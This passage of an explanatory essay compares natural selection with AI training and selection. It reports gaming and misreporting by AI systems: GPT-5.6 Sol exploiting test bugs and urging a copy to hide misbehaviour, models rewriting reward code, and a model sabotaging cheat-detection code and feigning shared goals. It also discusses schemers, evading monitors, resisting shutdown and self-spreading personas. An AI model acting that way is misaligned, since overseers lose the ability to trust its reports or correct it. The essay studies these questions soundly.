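The other half of the comparison also needs care, because adjusting a parameter is not the same as learning something. If a network of Llama's size stores two bits per parameter after a million updates, it has gained about 810,000 bits per update on average. This estimate is crude, but it would have to be thousands of times too high for natural selection to match it. Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right about the size of the difference, even though the limit they started from was wrong.

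### Why a narrow genome might have helped

Yudkowsky and Soares think more information per step makes matters worse, even though it lets an engineer specify the result more exactly. In their account, human ancestors did better if others took them for loyal friends. Genes had no room for a complete guide to faking loyalty, and people had to seem honest long before they were clever enough to judge when a lie was safe. Genes that made people really care about their friends were a simple way to produce loyal behaviour.

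A model trained by gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it doesn't need that shortcut. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that gradient descent somewhat favours simple solutions, but less than natural selection does. They also stress that a language model's task is to predict text. Someone can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk, and a model might likewise learn to predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly.

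Here evolution sometimes did instil real concern for others, which reverses its usual role in their argument. If they are right, the history of contraception makes AI training look better than it should, because gradient descent lacks a constraint that helped in the human case.

The account is hard to test, and they admit that biologists have no complete theory of how friendship evolved. They mention that male lions kill rivals' cubs. Lions have a genome about the same size as ours, so a small genome can't be enough to produce kindness. Group living, long childhoods and the difficulty of deceiving people one meets every day may have mattered more.

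A language model also has a simple solution available that genes did not. From reading a great deal of human writing, it already represents what a kind person would do in many situations. Tying its behaviour to that concept might take less change than storing thousands of separate rules for appearing kind. The LessWrong post on breeding emphasises this advantage, but concedes that a model can have a concept of human welfare without acting on it, since a model trained only to predict text can write a cruel character as readily as a kind one. Experiments are needed to determine whether further training ties the concept to the model's behaviour.

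The models of 2024 seemed shallow to Yudkowsky and Soares, who suspected that these models relied on a huge stock of fairly shallow patterns because they could take few steps in a row. Llama has 126 layers, each performing about four operations in sequence, so it can take only about 500 steps before it produces the next token. Models that write out their reasoning can take many more, and by August 2025 they already found the newer systems less shallow.

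### When selection and gradient descent coincide

Oliver Sourbut's 2022 result addresses the narrower question of whether keeping the better of several variants can amount to following a gradient. He treats a genome as a list of numbers that can vary smoothly. A parent splits into an exact copy and a mutant, whose numbers differ by a tiny random change m, equally likely to be in any direction. The fitter of the two is more likely to become the next parent.

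If ∇f is the direction in which fitness rises fastest, and φ is the angle between that direction and the mutation, the mutant's fitness differs from its parent's by

Δf ≈ |m| · |∇f| · cos φ

Mutations that increase fitness survive more often. For each mutation that deviates to one side of the steepest uphill direction, an equally likely one deviates to the other side by the same amount and has the same fitness. These sideways parts cancel, so the average surviving mutation points exactly in the direction of the fitness gradient, ∇f. Gradient descent follows the same rule, except that it moves downhill on the loss instead of uphill on fitness.

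For example, suppose that mutants with slightly longer legs win 51% of contests against the exact copy, mutants with shorter legs win 49%, and ear length makes no difference. The winning mutants' legs are longer by an average of 2% of the size of a mutation, and their average ear length doesn't change.

The result covers only the average direction in which the two processes move, and gradient descent can still move far faster. If the genome has a million numbers, typically only about a thousandth of a random mutation's length is in the uphill direction, and nearly all the rest is sideways. Gradient descent calculates the uphill or downhill direction directly.

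Sourbut set out his assumptions and said that none is wholly true of nature. Some are easy to relax. For example, the result still holds for larger populations if each mutation either takes over or disappears before the next one arises. The assumption of a fixed measure of fitness fails most seriously, because the value of having sons depends on how many sons everyone else has, and a fox's best speed depends on how fast the rabbits are. Sourbut therefore suggests that natural selection resembles gradient descent over short periods and, over longer ones, training in which programs compete against improving opponents. He also leaves out driving genes and everything an animal learns in its lifetime.

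A critic objected that even the randomness differs between ordinary training and Sourbut's model. In ordinary training, it comes from the choice of examples, so two parameters that rise and fall together on every example also move together at every update. Sourbut's random mutations would change them independently. Sourbut replied that he was claiming that his model belongs to a broad family of methods, not that it is identical to the one engineers use.

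The mathematics doesn't establish what the genome corresponds to. Grimmer also finds that evolution climbs a slope of fitness with random noise, but in his model evolution adjusts the inborn settings and learning rules. One can accept every step of Sourbut's proof and still agree with Pope that a network's parameters are more like a brain than a genome.

Some LessWrong readers suggested comparing the analogies by what they have predicted. One listed features that evolution and neural networks share, such as doing badly outside familiar conditions and losing abilities they no longer need. Another replied that such parallels are easy to find afterwards. He added that ideas from the brain have helped people design networks, but he knew of no case where ideas from evolution had done so.

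### Designers who stay and designers who leave

William MacAskill's main objection to the 2025 book is that evolution wasn't directed at producing animals that would pursue fitness in unfamiliar environments, whereas developers will try to make AI systems that behave well in them. Developers can also shape one mind in fine detail and train against a general desire for power, which evolution often favoured.

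Jeremy Gillen, an AI safety researcher, answered that this misses the book's argument. As he reads it, the book uses evolution only to argue that even a single training run affects a system's preferences in complicated and poorly understood ways. The pessimistic conclusion depends on further premises, for example that some problems are hard to find and others are hard to fix. MacAskill's points concern people who inspect a system and change its training, so in Gillen's view they are relevant to those premises and not to the analogy. Gillen thinks the odd behaviour of present models is enough to show that current ways of finding and fixing problems don't work well.

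A commenter found this too generous to the book, which never separates a single training run from the whole process of development. Developers look at results partway through and adjust, and the commenter didn't recall the book carefully discussing the implications. Gillen's reading makes the analogy easier to defend but less informative. If evolution supports only the claim that training has complicated effects, it supports something nearly everyone in the dispute already accepts.

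Byrnes imagines a designer, Ev, who has intentions, unlike natural selection. She gives humans a powerful learning algorithm, pain to keep them from injury, and a liking for sweetness so they will eat well. She tests her design on the African savannah, adjusts it until it works, and leaves it alone for 100,000 years.

When the designer returns, people care about horoscopes and tattoos. She gave them curiosity so that they would explore their surroundings, but they explore imaginary worlds on screens without leaving the house. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take drugs to suppress it. Each part of her design made sense for the savannah, and she would have struggled to predict any of these outcomes in detail.

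Ev controlled the criterion as a breeder does, so such control doesn't prevent surprises. But she also left, and a breeder who came back every year could have responded when the first sugary drink appeared. Byrnes has her leave because he expects AI systems to eventually act and invent things without detailed human approval. Christiano expects people to keep checking and retraining systems as they improve.

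Developers may not be able to check how an AI system would behave in the situation that matters most. A commenter under Gillen's post argued that the breeding analogy leaves out the last step, when a system that has always worked under supervision gains the option of taking over. Developers could give it a little power at a time, but a system might behave well with a little and badly with a lot. They could also stage a situation in which it seems to have total power, but a capable system might not believe it, just as a person wouldn't believe she had become emperor of the galaxy if someone told her so. Belyaev's staff didn't have this problem, because a fox that disliked people didn't know that snapping at a hand would keep it from being bred.

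## Language models trained on rewards

Companies first train a language model to predict text, then train it further with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and an update to the parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The model's training text includes descriptions of how people train AI systems, so the model, unlike Belyaev's foxes, can sometimes work out what will earn a high reward. Researchers can now compare the results of this training with what human evolution would lead them to expect.

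### Fitness as an end and as a means

In *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2023) imagines that human technology stays at its present level while natural selection keeps acting on people for vastly longer. He asks which people would eventually be most common. They might value genetic fitness for its own sake. They might value something very close to it, such as having as many children as possible, without thinking about fitness. Or they might care about some other long-term cause and spread their genes to give that cause more power later.

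People today mostly value things that correlate with fitness, but Carlsmith notes that pleasure and status are rather poor substitutes for it. People learned only recently that selection acts on them, so they have had little time to pursue fitness deliberately. Carlsmith has no firm view about who would win in the end, and he grants the familiar objections that genomes only build brains and that culture shapes values.

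Each outcome has a counterpart in AI training.

| What a person might value | What a trained model might value |
|---|---|
| Genetic fitness itself | The task the engineers specified, or the reward itself |
| Having many children | Something else that went along with reward in training |
| Another long-term cause, with fitness as a means | Another long-term goal, with reward as a means to power |

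The top row contains two very different models. A model that engineers reward for collecting gold coins might learn to pursue the coins, as intended, or it might learn to pursue the reward itself. Nobody could tell which it had learned until it found a way to get the reward without the coins.

Carlsmith calls a model in the bottom row a schemer. His gut estimate is a chance of about 25% that developers would get one if they used ordinary methods to train a model that pursues goals, understands its own situation and is somewhat more capable than people. He is concerned mainly because almost any ambitious long-term goal would give a model a reason to score well in training, whereas few goals of other kinds would lead to such good scores. However, a schemer has to work out when to behave, and that effort may lower its reward.

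Gradient descent also moves in small steps. Turning a model that wants coins now into one that wants coins for ever, and behaves well to get them, might require many changes that bring no reward until the last one is in place. Carlsmith takes this obstacle seriously but doesn't think it rules schemers out, since people have wrongly made the same argument against the evolution of the eye.

### What reward does to a network

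Many people expected a system trained on reward to end up wanting reward. The AI researcher Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that this was a mistake, and his argument is the machine-learning counterpart of the claim that animals execute adaptations. In a common family of training methods, each parameter θ changes after an attempt by

Δθ = η · A · ∂ log π / ∂θ

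where π is the probability that the model gave to the attempt it made, A is how much better than usual the attempt scored, and η sets the size of the step. The derivative gives the direction that would make the same attempt more likely next time. The reward enters only through A, which determines how far the parameter moves and whether it moves forwards or back. Nothing in the formula requires the network to contain any idea of reward.

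Turner gives the example of a person who presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's neural network was computing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later learned what the button does, seized it and pressed it, it would train itself to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor. A robot that cares about putting rubbish in the bin therefore has a reason not to press it.

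Turner argues that selecting for models that get a lot of reward needn't produce models that have reward as a goal. By the same reasoning, natural selection should have produced animals that pursue genetic fitness, and it didn't. Selecting for reward also selects equally strongly for everything that reliably accompanies it, like the red doors in the maze example. Like the existence proof in "Risks from Learned Optimization", the evolutionary case can't settle how often models will have reward as a goal, and Turner doesn't claim that it does.

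His footnotes contain some evidence against his claim. He thinks most people would rather enjoy pizza without eating it than eat it without enjoying it, so people do seem to care somewhat about the reward itself. *Two notions of a goal*, a LessWrong post that discusses his claim, argues that evolution is an unhelpful illustration of the distinction between how a system learns and what it then aims at, because the distinction already applies to what people learn within one lifetime.

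*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports an objection from the essayist Gwern Branwen that reward is the target for a broad range of learning methods. Some game-playing programs, for instance, search possible future positions for ones that lead to a win, which is what their training rewards. Turner's argument covers only methods that strengthen past behaviour without planning ahead in this way. But a network trained by such a method might learn to plan, and what it would plan for is an open question.

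Turner's robot had to learn about the button from scratch, after it already cared about rubbish, but a language model learns about reward from text before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen thoughts about reward from the start. Turner said in 2022 that he had not yet analysed this case. He has since granted that this early knowledge makes reward-seeking more likely than he had thought, though he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce reward-seeking by itself.

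Direct evidence on whether language models seek reward itself is limited. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model on a series of tasks in which increasingly serious cheating was rewarded, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote that code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Models sometimes write about getting a high score while they work, but this doesn't establish that they pursue one for its own sake. A model may use "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or imitate what it has read about AI systems.

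### Selection among patterns of thought

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed a more general account in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat training as selection among patterns of thought, in which a pattern persists if it causes behaviour that training reinforces. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up by one of them, describes how a pattern produces an action, the action earns reward, the reward strengthens the pattern, and the pattern then influences what the model does after release.

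Patterns can survive by aiming at different points along this chain. Fitness-seekers aim at reward or at keeping their influence over the model. Schemers aim at something further on, such as long-term power, and need influence to get it. Kludges combine aims from earlier in the chain, such as passing a test or flattering the user.

Suppose engineers train a coding model in rounds. In each round, the model answers many problems, and the engineers train it on the answers that pass the tests. Any approach passes on 80% of the problems. On the other 20%, the tests contain a mistake, so only an answer written to fit the mistake passes. A pattern that does what the user wants therefore passes 80% of the time, while patterns that fit answers to the tests pass every time.

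The rule for allele frequency applies, with the pass rate as fitness, if each round of training exactly reproduces the mix of patterns that produced the passing answers. The starting shares below are invented.

| What the pattern aims at | Start | After 10 rounds | After 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants | 90% | 49% | 9% |
| Reward | 4% | 20% | 36% |
| Passing tests, out of habit | 5% | 25% | 45% |
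| Power later, with reward as a means | 1% | 5% | 9% |

Selection acts on behaviour, and the bottom three patterns behave identically in training, so they keep their starting ratio of 4 to 5 to 1. Whatever made one of them more common at the start, such as the model's pretraining text, still determines which is more common at the end.

Now suppose the engineers discover the problem and start to catch half of the answers written to fit a mistake, while keeping 60% of the answers that report the mistake instead. The habit of fitting answers to tests now succeeds on 90% of problems, and a pattern that reports mistakes succeeds on 92%. The better scoring slowly removes the fixed habit, but a pattern that aims at reward or power can survive by switching to reporting mistakes if it can detect that this succeeds more often.

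After release, these patterns can lead to different behaviour. Given a chance to disable the software that monitors it, a model with only a habit of passing tests would probably have no reason to do so. A reward-seeker might disable it if that raised its score, and a schemer might if it expected to succeed. The follow-up argues more generally that cheating driven by a reward-seeking motive would be worrying in a much more capable model, because the model would look for new ways to get reward, whereas a kludge tuned to the training tasks is unlikely to produce competent new plans.

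The example makes patterns of thought look more like alleles than they probably are, because a real network may not contain separate patterns that training can copy one at a time. According to the follow-up, the model also leaves out an AI system's reflection on its own aims, which might be the main cause of its motives.

An unintended motive need not be dangerous. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* uses the example of hunger, which natural selection shaped and which people can now satisfy cheaply. A well-fed person has little reason to steal food, even though hunger isn't a wish for genetic fitness. On this view, an AI system's preferences become dangerous when it can best satisfy them by getting round its developers' control. Satisfying a model's preferences would help if it seeks a good score, but not if it seeks as much power as it can get.

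### GPT-5.6 Sol's test results

Researchers showed in 2021 and 2022 that small game-playing agents could skilfully pursue the wrong goal in new levels. A simulated mouse, for example, went to the corner where the cheese had been during training. Researchers now also have evidence from larger models doing realistic work.

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. The test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

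METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test or uses methods the task forbids. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
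|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR warns that none of these figures is a robust measurement of what the model can do. The highest is not evidence of extraordinary ability, and METR doesn't think the model is far ahead of its rivals. But the difference between the first and last rows gives a rough idea of how far a score can depart from what the testers meant to measure. As with Wade's beetles, there were several ways to meet the numerical target, including some that nobody intended.

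The figures can't show why the model cheated, because a habit of passing tests and a desire for high scores would both lead it to cheat. METR was testing the model, not training it, so cheating brought no reward in the technical sense. Cheating anyway fits a habit carried over from training, much as people still enjoy sweetness that supplies no energy. It would also fit a reward-seeker that couldn't tell a test from training, or one that cared about scores in any setting. METR adds that the wording of the instructions can affect how often models cheat.

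### Honest answers that taught cheating

If training reinforces more than the outcome, a model could learn to cheat even when engineers reward only honest work. Azarbal and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the listed tests was wrong, so it could pass them all only by writing a special case for that test. In the prompt, they told it to pass the tests even if it had to do this, and that it would get no reward otherwise. It wrote special cases 28% of the time.

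They then sampled ten answers to each problem, kept honest ones and removed any remaining special cases. This left 146 examples, many of which they checked by hand. They trained one copy of the model on these examples with the original prompt, and another with the encouragement to cheat removed from the prompt. They tested both on new problems of the same kind.

The copy trained with the original prompt cheated less than before, while the copy trained without the encouragement cheated significantly more, even though it had learned only from honest answers.

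The reasoning before the answers may explain this. It mentioned the tests in half of the examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. Training a model on a random sample of its own writing, under the prompt that produced it, changes the model little on average because the sample already matches what it tends to write. Under the original prompt, the main effect therefore came from removing the special cases. Without the encouragement, the model also learned to think about passing tests without being asked to, and this outweighed the effect of the honest answers.

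The talk about tests did not make the answers more honest, but it was in the same examples, so training reproduced it too. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which an allele spreads because it sits near a helpful one on the same chromosome.

Azarbal and colleagues trained other OpenAI models on the same examples without the encouragement. After this training, GPT-4o cheated more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had cheated a lot to begin with, cheated less. But in every case, removing the encouragement led to more cheating than keeping it.

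Turner, who supervised the work, sees the result as support for his view that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. One commenter doubted this, arguing that training a model on written reasoning makes similar reasoning more likely but doesn't necessarily strengthen the hidden process that originally produced the answer. The parameters could instead change in whatever way most easily produces the written reasoning. Others suggested training on the answers alone to check whether the reasoning was responsible, and Azarbal agreed that this would be valuable. Her team also says the effect is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

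Still, the experiment counts against any account in which only the final behaviour matters. A fox that considered biting Belyaev's staff and then licked their hands would have got the same score as one that never considered it. Training can reinforce or discourage a language model's reasoning as well as its behaviour, so engineers can influence more than a breeder can, but they can also make more mistakes.

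### Broad changes from narrow training

In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported training GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which it wrote code with security holes without telling the user. The model then gave alarming answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying that AI systems should enslave people. It did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Few people on either side of the evolution dispute had predicted this result. When the training examples included a user who asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the model wrote the same code but still answered other questions normally.

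Anthropic found something similar with reinforcement learning. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it in some of the company's real training environments where those methods worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to cooperate with people who had harmful aims and to pretend to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

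Ordinary safety training made this model behave well in conversations, but not on longer tasks where it acted on its own. Telling the model in its training instructions that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated, but its other bad behaviour fell by at least 75%.

A gene often affects several traits, so a biologist might have expected side effects. But selection on behaviour doesn't explain why permission to cheat should matter, since the model cheated and got its reward either way. The beetles that ate eggs couldn't have been affected by what the experimenter called that behaviour. Permission probably matters to the model's training because human writing links cheating with other kinds of bad conduct, and a model that has learned from this writing can become more like a dishonest character in general. If the instructions allow the cheating, it no longer implies a bad character.

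Rewarding the wrong behaviour did far more damage than one would expect from the score alone, which supports those who expect training to affect motives unpredictably. But the damage followed ordinary human ideas about character, and researchers detected it and greatly reduced it by changing a few words. These findings are harder to reconcile with the view that training will produce motives as hard to foresee as the taste for sucralose.

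### Models that know what people meant

Unlike early humans, who had no concept of genetic fitness, present models can usually explain what their developers want, and they often act accordingly. Even in Azarbal's experiment, where the prompt encouraged cheating and threatened to withhold reward, GPT-4o-mini did not special-case the tests in 72% of its answers. The model may have overlooked the tests in some of these answers, since half of the honest examples never mentioned them. In others, it noticed that a test was wrong and wrote the correct function anyway.

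*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* offers an explanation close to Pope's. A model learns very early, from human writing, what people mean by honesty and helpfulness, and this makes later training more likely to build the model's motives around these ideas.

The same knowledge makes the other outcomes easier to reach, because a model that understands honesty can also understand how its developers check for it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the tests it was taking, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

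METR nevertheless found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected and shared these incidents, because this suggests that the company would also notice something worse. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information, though METR says this review did not change its conclusions. METR also credits OpenAI with not penalising models for what they write in their reasoning, since such penalties could teach them to conceal their intentions. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far less misbehaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection rather than to behave well.

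## AI systems that are themselves copied and selected

A neural network's parameters have no rivals and leave no copies, so training only partly resembles natural selection. But after training a model, a company runs many copies of it. People also copy prompts, the instructions that make a chatbot behave in a particular way. Models and prompts vary, and people copy some far more than others, so they may literally be replicators. If so, the biology would apply to them directly, even if gradient descent had nothing in common with evolution.

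### What selection requires

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, starts from the best-known minimal conditions for natural selection, which come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Members of a population must differ, some kinds must survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring must resemble their parents in the features that cause this difference in success. AI models seem to meet these conditions, but so do many other products that companies sell.

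The conditions leave open how much selection will achieve. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Yudkowsky replied to Perry Metzger, who had predicted that natural selection would continue indefinitely. Metzger thought that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics were enough. Yudkowsky asked how strong the selection would be, and used the Price equation to answer. Its simplest form is

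Δz̄ = cov(w/w̄, z)

where z is some characteristic, Δz̄ is the change in its average over one generation, w is the number of copies an individual leaves, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance is the average of the product of two quantities minus the product of their averages. It is positive when individuals with more of the characteristic leave more copies.

Suppose ten prompts circulate on a forum, and five of them end with a line asking the reader to post the prompt elsewhere. Let z be 1 for a prompt with the line and 0 for one without, and let w be the number of copies readers make of it. Readers make three copies of each prompt with the line and one of each prompt without it, then stop seeing the old posts. The average, w̄, is two copies, so w/w̄ is 1.5 with the line and 0.5 without. The product of w/w̄ and z averages 0.75 and the product of their averages is 0.5, so their covariance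 is 0.25. The share of prompts with the line therefore rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75% (15 of the 20 new copies).

This assumes that readers copy the prompts exactly. If they leave out the line half the time, only 7.5 of the 20 new copies will have it on average, and its share will fall to 37.5%, even though readers still copy prompts with the line three times as often. The full Price equation has a second term for changes during copying, which here is −0.375. If this continues, the line's share will settle at 25%. If readers leave it out more than two thirds of the time, it will disappear.

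### Why competition is not enough

Yudkowsky's main example is corporations, which compete, sometimes produce spin-offs and sometimes fail. A spin-off may not resemble its parent much, because a company's character depends heavily on its leaders, who can't be copied. If each spin-off kept half of what made its parent unusual, only a sixteenth would remain after four generations. DNA copying, by contrast, makes about one error per 100 million letters per generation. An allele with a 3% advantage can therefore take 768 generations to spread and still be intact when a later mutation builds on it.

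Yudkowsky compares bankruptcy removing incompetent companies to short-lived stars disappearing from the night sky. The surviving stars don't pass on their long lives to new stars, so nobody expects stars to contain complicated machinery for burning longer. Companies do have complicated features, but people designed them, and bankruptcy only selects among the results.

Self-copying molecular machines would have the opposite problem, because they might copy themselves too well. The Foresight Institute, which studies nanotechnology, has suggested encrypting the machines' instructions so that a single error would scramble everything. Yudkowsky imagines an error outside the instructions that still gets through and lets a machine copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. Even if the error correlated perfectly with faster copying, the covariance would be tiny because the difference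 in speed is tiny. The machines would also soon run out of material. If each weighed a trillionth of a gram, one machine's descendants would weigh as much as the Earth after about 130 doublings, and few generations could follow.

Yudkowsky concludes that to build complex adaptations, selection needs large differences in both characteristics and reproduction, and a lasting link between the two. It also needs accurate inheritance over many generations, with new individuals replacing a large part of the population in each one.

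The table compares three kinds of copying in AI. Its generation lengths come from Lo and Zhao's *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) and from *Persona Parasitology*, a LessWrong post about chatbot characters.

| | Copies of one finished model | Successive models | Prompts that people share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Almost none | Mostly planned changes by engineers | Users and chatbots rewrite the text |
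| Inheritance | Exact | Partial, with borrowing between companies | Depends on how closely people copy |
| Length of a generation | None, since the copies don't change | About three months to a year | Days to weeks |

So far, none of these looks capable of building anything as complicated as an eye by selection alone. But one reader of Yudkowsky's post pointed out that selection can do a lot of damage without building anything. Suppose engineers make machines that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. A single mutation that breaks the circuit would produce a machine whose descendants never stop. Engineers have already put the complicated parts into AI systems, so selection might do damage just by favouring versions without a safeguard.

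### Hendrycks's argument

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that competition between companies and between countries will probably weaken safety measures, which would let natural selection largely determine which AI systems survive. Since natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, he concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, with little regard for people.

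He illustrates this with a fictional future in which companies give AI agents goals and constraints. Most companies tell their agents not to break the law, but a less responsible one tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. That agent has every option the others have and more, so it generally does better, and rivals copy it. Managers who have seen no mistakes for months stop checking the agents' work. Eventually the agents design their own successors, and people's intentions matter even less.

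In Hendrycks's story, the less responsible company gets exactly the agent it asked for, unlike the engineers in the argument from contraception, whose systems don't end up with the goal they wanted. Reliably training AI systems to have a chosen goal therefore wouldn't solve the problem he describes. He stresses that even if some developers build altruistic systems, others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them.

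Hendrycks doubts that kinship or returned favours, which can lead animals to help each other, would make advanced AI systems care about people. People and AI systems share no ancestor, so their relatedness (r in Hamilton's rule) would be zero, and favours from people may be of little use to a system that can do everything better itself.

How soon this could happen depends on the size of the advantage and the length of a generation. At four generations a year, a type of agent with the same 1% advantage as the allele in the first worked example would take 115 years to grow from a 1% share to half. With a 20% advantage, it would take about six years. Hendrycks expects generations to become much shorter once AI systems develop other AI systems, perhaps with several in a few minutes. At ten minutes per generation, an agent type with the 1% advantage would reach half in just over three days.

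### AI as a domesticated species

Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, which apply to selective breeding as well as to evolution in the wild. But his evidence for selfishness comes from evolution in the wild, where nobody chooses which animals breed. Selective breeding has often made dogs more obedient and less aggressive.

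Boudry and Friederich consider a species domesticated as long as people control its reproduction. By this test AI systems are domesticated too, since GPT-4 didn't produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself that competed in the wild. They add that AI companies make large planned changes and borrow from each other, whereas natural selection mostly works on small changes within separate lines of descent.

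Calling genes selfish explains little when someone else does the selecting. Breeders' preference for cute dogs explains a cocker spaniel's looks without the added claim that its genes make it cute to trick breeders into copying them.

Domestication doesn't guarantee safety. An army could select AI systems for how well they kill, just as some breeders have selected dogs for viciousness. Those breeders intended the result, but competition between companies might produce selfish systems that nobody wanted. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying and nuclear power became safer despite competition, because customers and regulators demanded it. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. They concede that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and engineers understand its workings poorly, but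 point out that breeders also worked for centuries without understanding heredity.

The comparison with airlines leaves out who suffers the harm. Passengers choose the airline and can die if the plane crashes, so they have a reason to pay for safety. In Hendrycks's story, the company that buys the agent profits from its undetected crimes, while other people are harmed by them. Liability laws could change this, but then lawmakers rather than customers would be restraining the agents.

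Boudry and Friederich also consider an AI system that works out what people are selecting for and hides its selfishness. They reply that a system would already have to be selfish to do this, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair reply to the claim that selfishness comes from natural selection, but it is less reassuring about deception, because a schemer in Carlsmith's sense needs only some long-term goal, which ordinary training might supply. Boudry and Friederich treat such cases as outside their subject.

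They agree with Hendrycks that if AI systems went feral, copying themselves without human supervision, and the copies varied, competition for computing power and money could favour the ones that resisted shutdown. Even then, intelligent systems might plan their successors, which wouldn't be blind selection either. The two sides therefore disagree mostly about whether people will keep control of copying and what people will select for while they have it.

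### Personas that spread through their users

A chatbot's character, or persona, can start spreading without supervision even if the AI system never escapes with its own parameters, because users can copy the persona. They may need only a few paragraphs of text to do so. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) describes personas that encouraged their users to spread text from which other chatbots could recreate them.

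Most of the cases she found began with GPT-4o, which many people used through ChatGPT. She found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sharp increase at the start of April. Users said they had "awakened" a persona, which typically claimed to be self-aware and wrote at length about spirals and recursion. They posted its writings on Reddit, and soon the chatbot was writing most of their comments.

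Many of these users then started projects with their personas. Some spread what Lopez calls seeds, prompts designed to produce more personas of the same kind. Others made spores, records that let a particular persona continue in a new conversation or a different model. Some wrote manifestos, often with the stated aim of getting their ideas into the training text of future models. When Lopez tried a few seeds on ChatGPT 5, a later model, they produced a similar persona about half the time.

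Lopez searched by hand through hundreds, possibly thousands, of Reddit accounts and a few other websites. In the comments on her post, she said she had recorded 115 cases and guessed that there were between 2,000 and tens of thousands in total. She had found only a few transcripts of the conversations in which personas first appeared.

This method shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are or how they typically develop. A search of Reddit mostly finds people who post there, so it isn't surprising that these people spread their personas' writings. It would miss people who talked to a similar persona in private and lost interest. Lopez calls the projects a very consistent development, whereas CivAI's *Parasitic AI* says they occurred in about 30% of cases. The share could be even lower among all users with such a persona.

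Much of the interpretation is conjecture. Lopez blames the 27 March 2025 update to GPT-4o, mainly because of its timing. She considers several possibilities, including that the personas are friendly beings with few ways to get what they want, and that they are deliberately preparing a takeover. She thinks it most likely that the parasitic behaviour mostly arose without malice. She calls a persona a parasite only if it harms its user, usually by encouraging false beliefs. But she left out most details of these beliefs to protect the people involved, so readers can't check how common the harm was.

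One commenter objected that the users' own beliefs explain what they did, since someone who thinks a conscious being is in trouble will naturally try to help it. The commenter compared the post to an account of Christianity as a strange text that infects people and makes them build churches, with no mention of what Christians believe. Another reader liked the approach because a claim can spread whether or not it is true. The first commenter replied that nobody can predict which texts will spread without knowing why people choose to pass them on.

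Both could be right, since a gene's success also depends on the details of the body it affects. But selection may not have shaped these texts at all. Lopez writes that the main themes seem to have arisen independently in most cases, and that some users were upset to find that other people had the same insights. If the themes did arise independently, the personas resemble each other because similar conversations with the same model produce similar results, not because one descends from another. The sudden rise in April also suggests a change in the model more than a gradual improvement in the prompts.

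Researchers could look for descent by collecting seeds over time and checking whether later ones share accidental features with earlier ones, as biologists do with mutations. They would also need to show that some versions get copied more because of their wording. One commenter doubted that anything like evolution could happen unless companies trained new models on the posts. But people can copy and alter a prompt without new training, so a prompt could in principle evolve while the model stayed the same.

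*Persona Parasitology* treats the text pattern as the replicator and the persona as one of its effects. On this view, a sincerely kind persona could still belong to a pattern that spreads by harming people. Like a driving gene, the pattern could spread in ways that harm whoever carries it.

How much harm a persona does should depend on how it spreads. A persona that survives through a long private relationship depends on the user staying well enough to keep coming back, while one that spreads through Reddit posts needs the user only until the posts are up. One that spreads through text in training data depends on the user even less, and patterns that pass directly between AI systems would face no selection against harming people. The post therefore predicts that different routes will produce distinct types of persona. It says that if the personas still all look much the same in late 2026,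 that would be evidence against strong selection. The test is rather weak, though, because the post acknowledges that there may have been too few generations by then.

### When helping people leads to more copies

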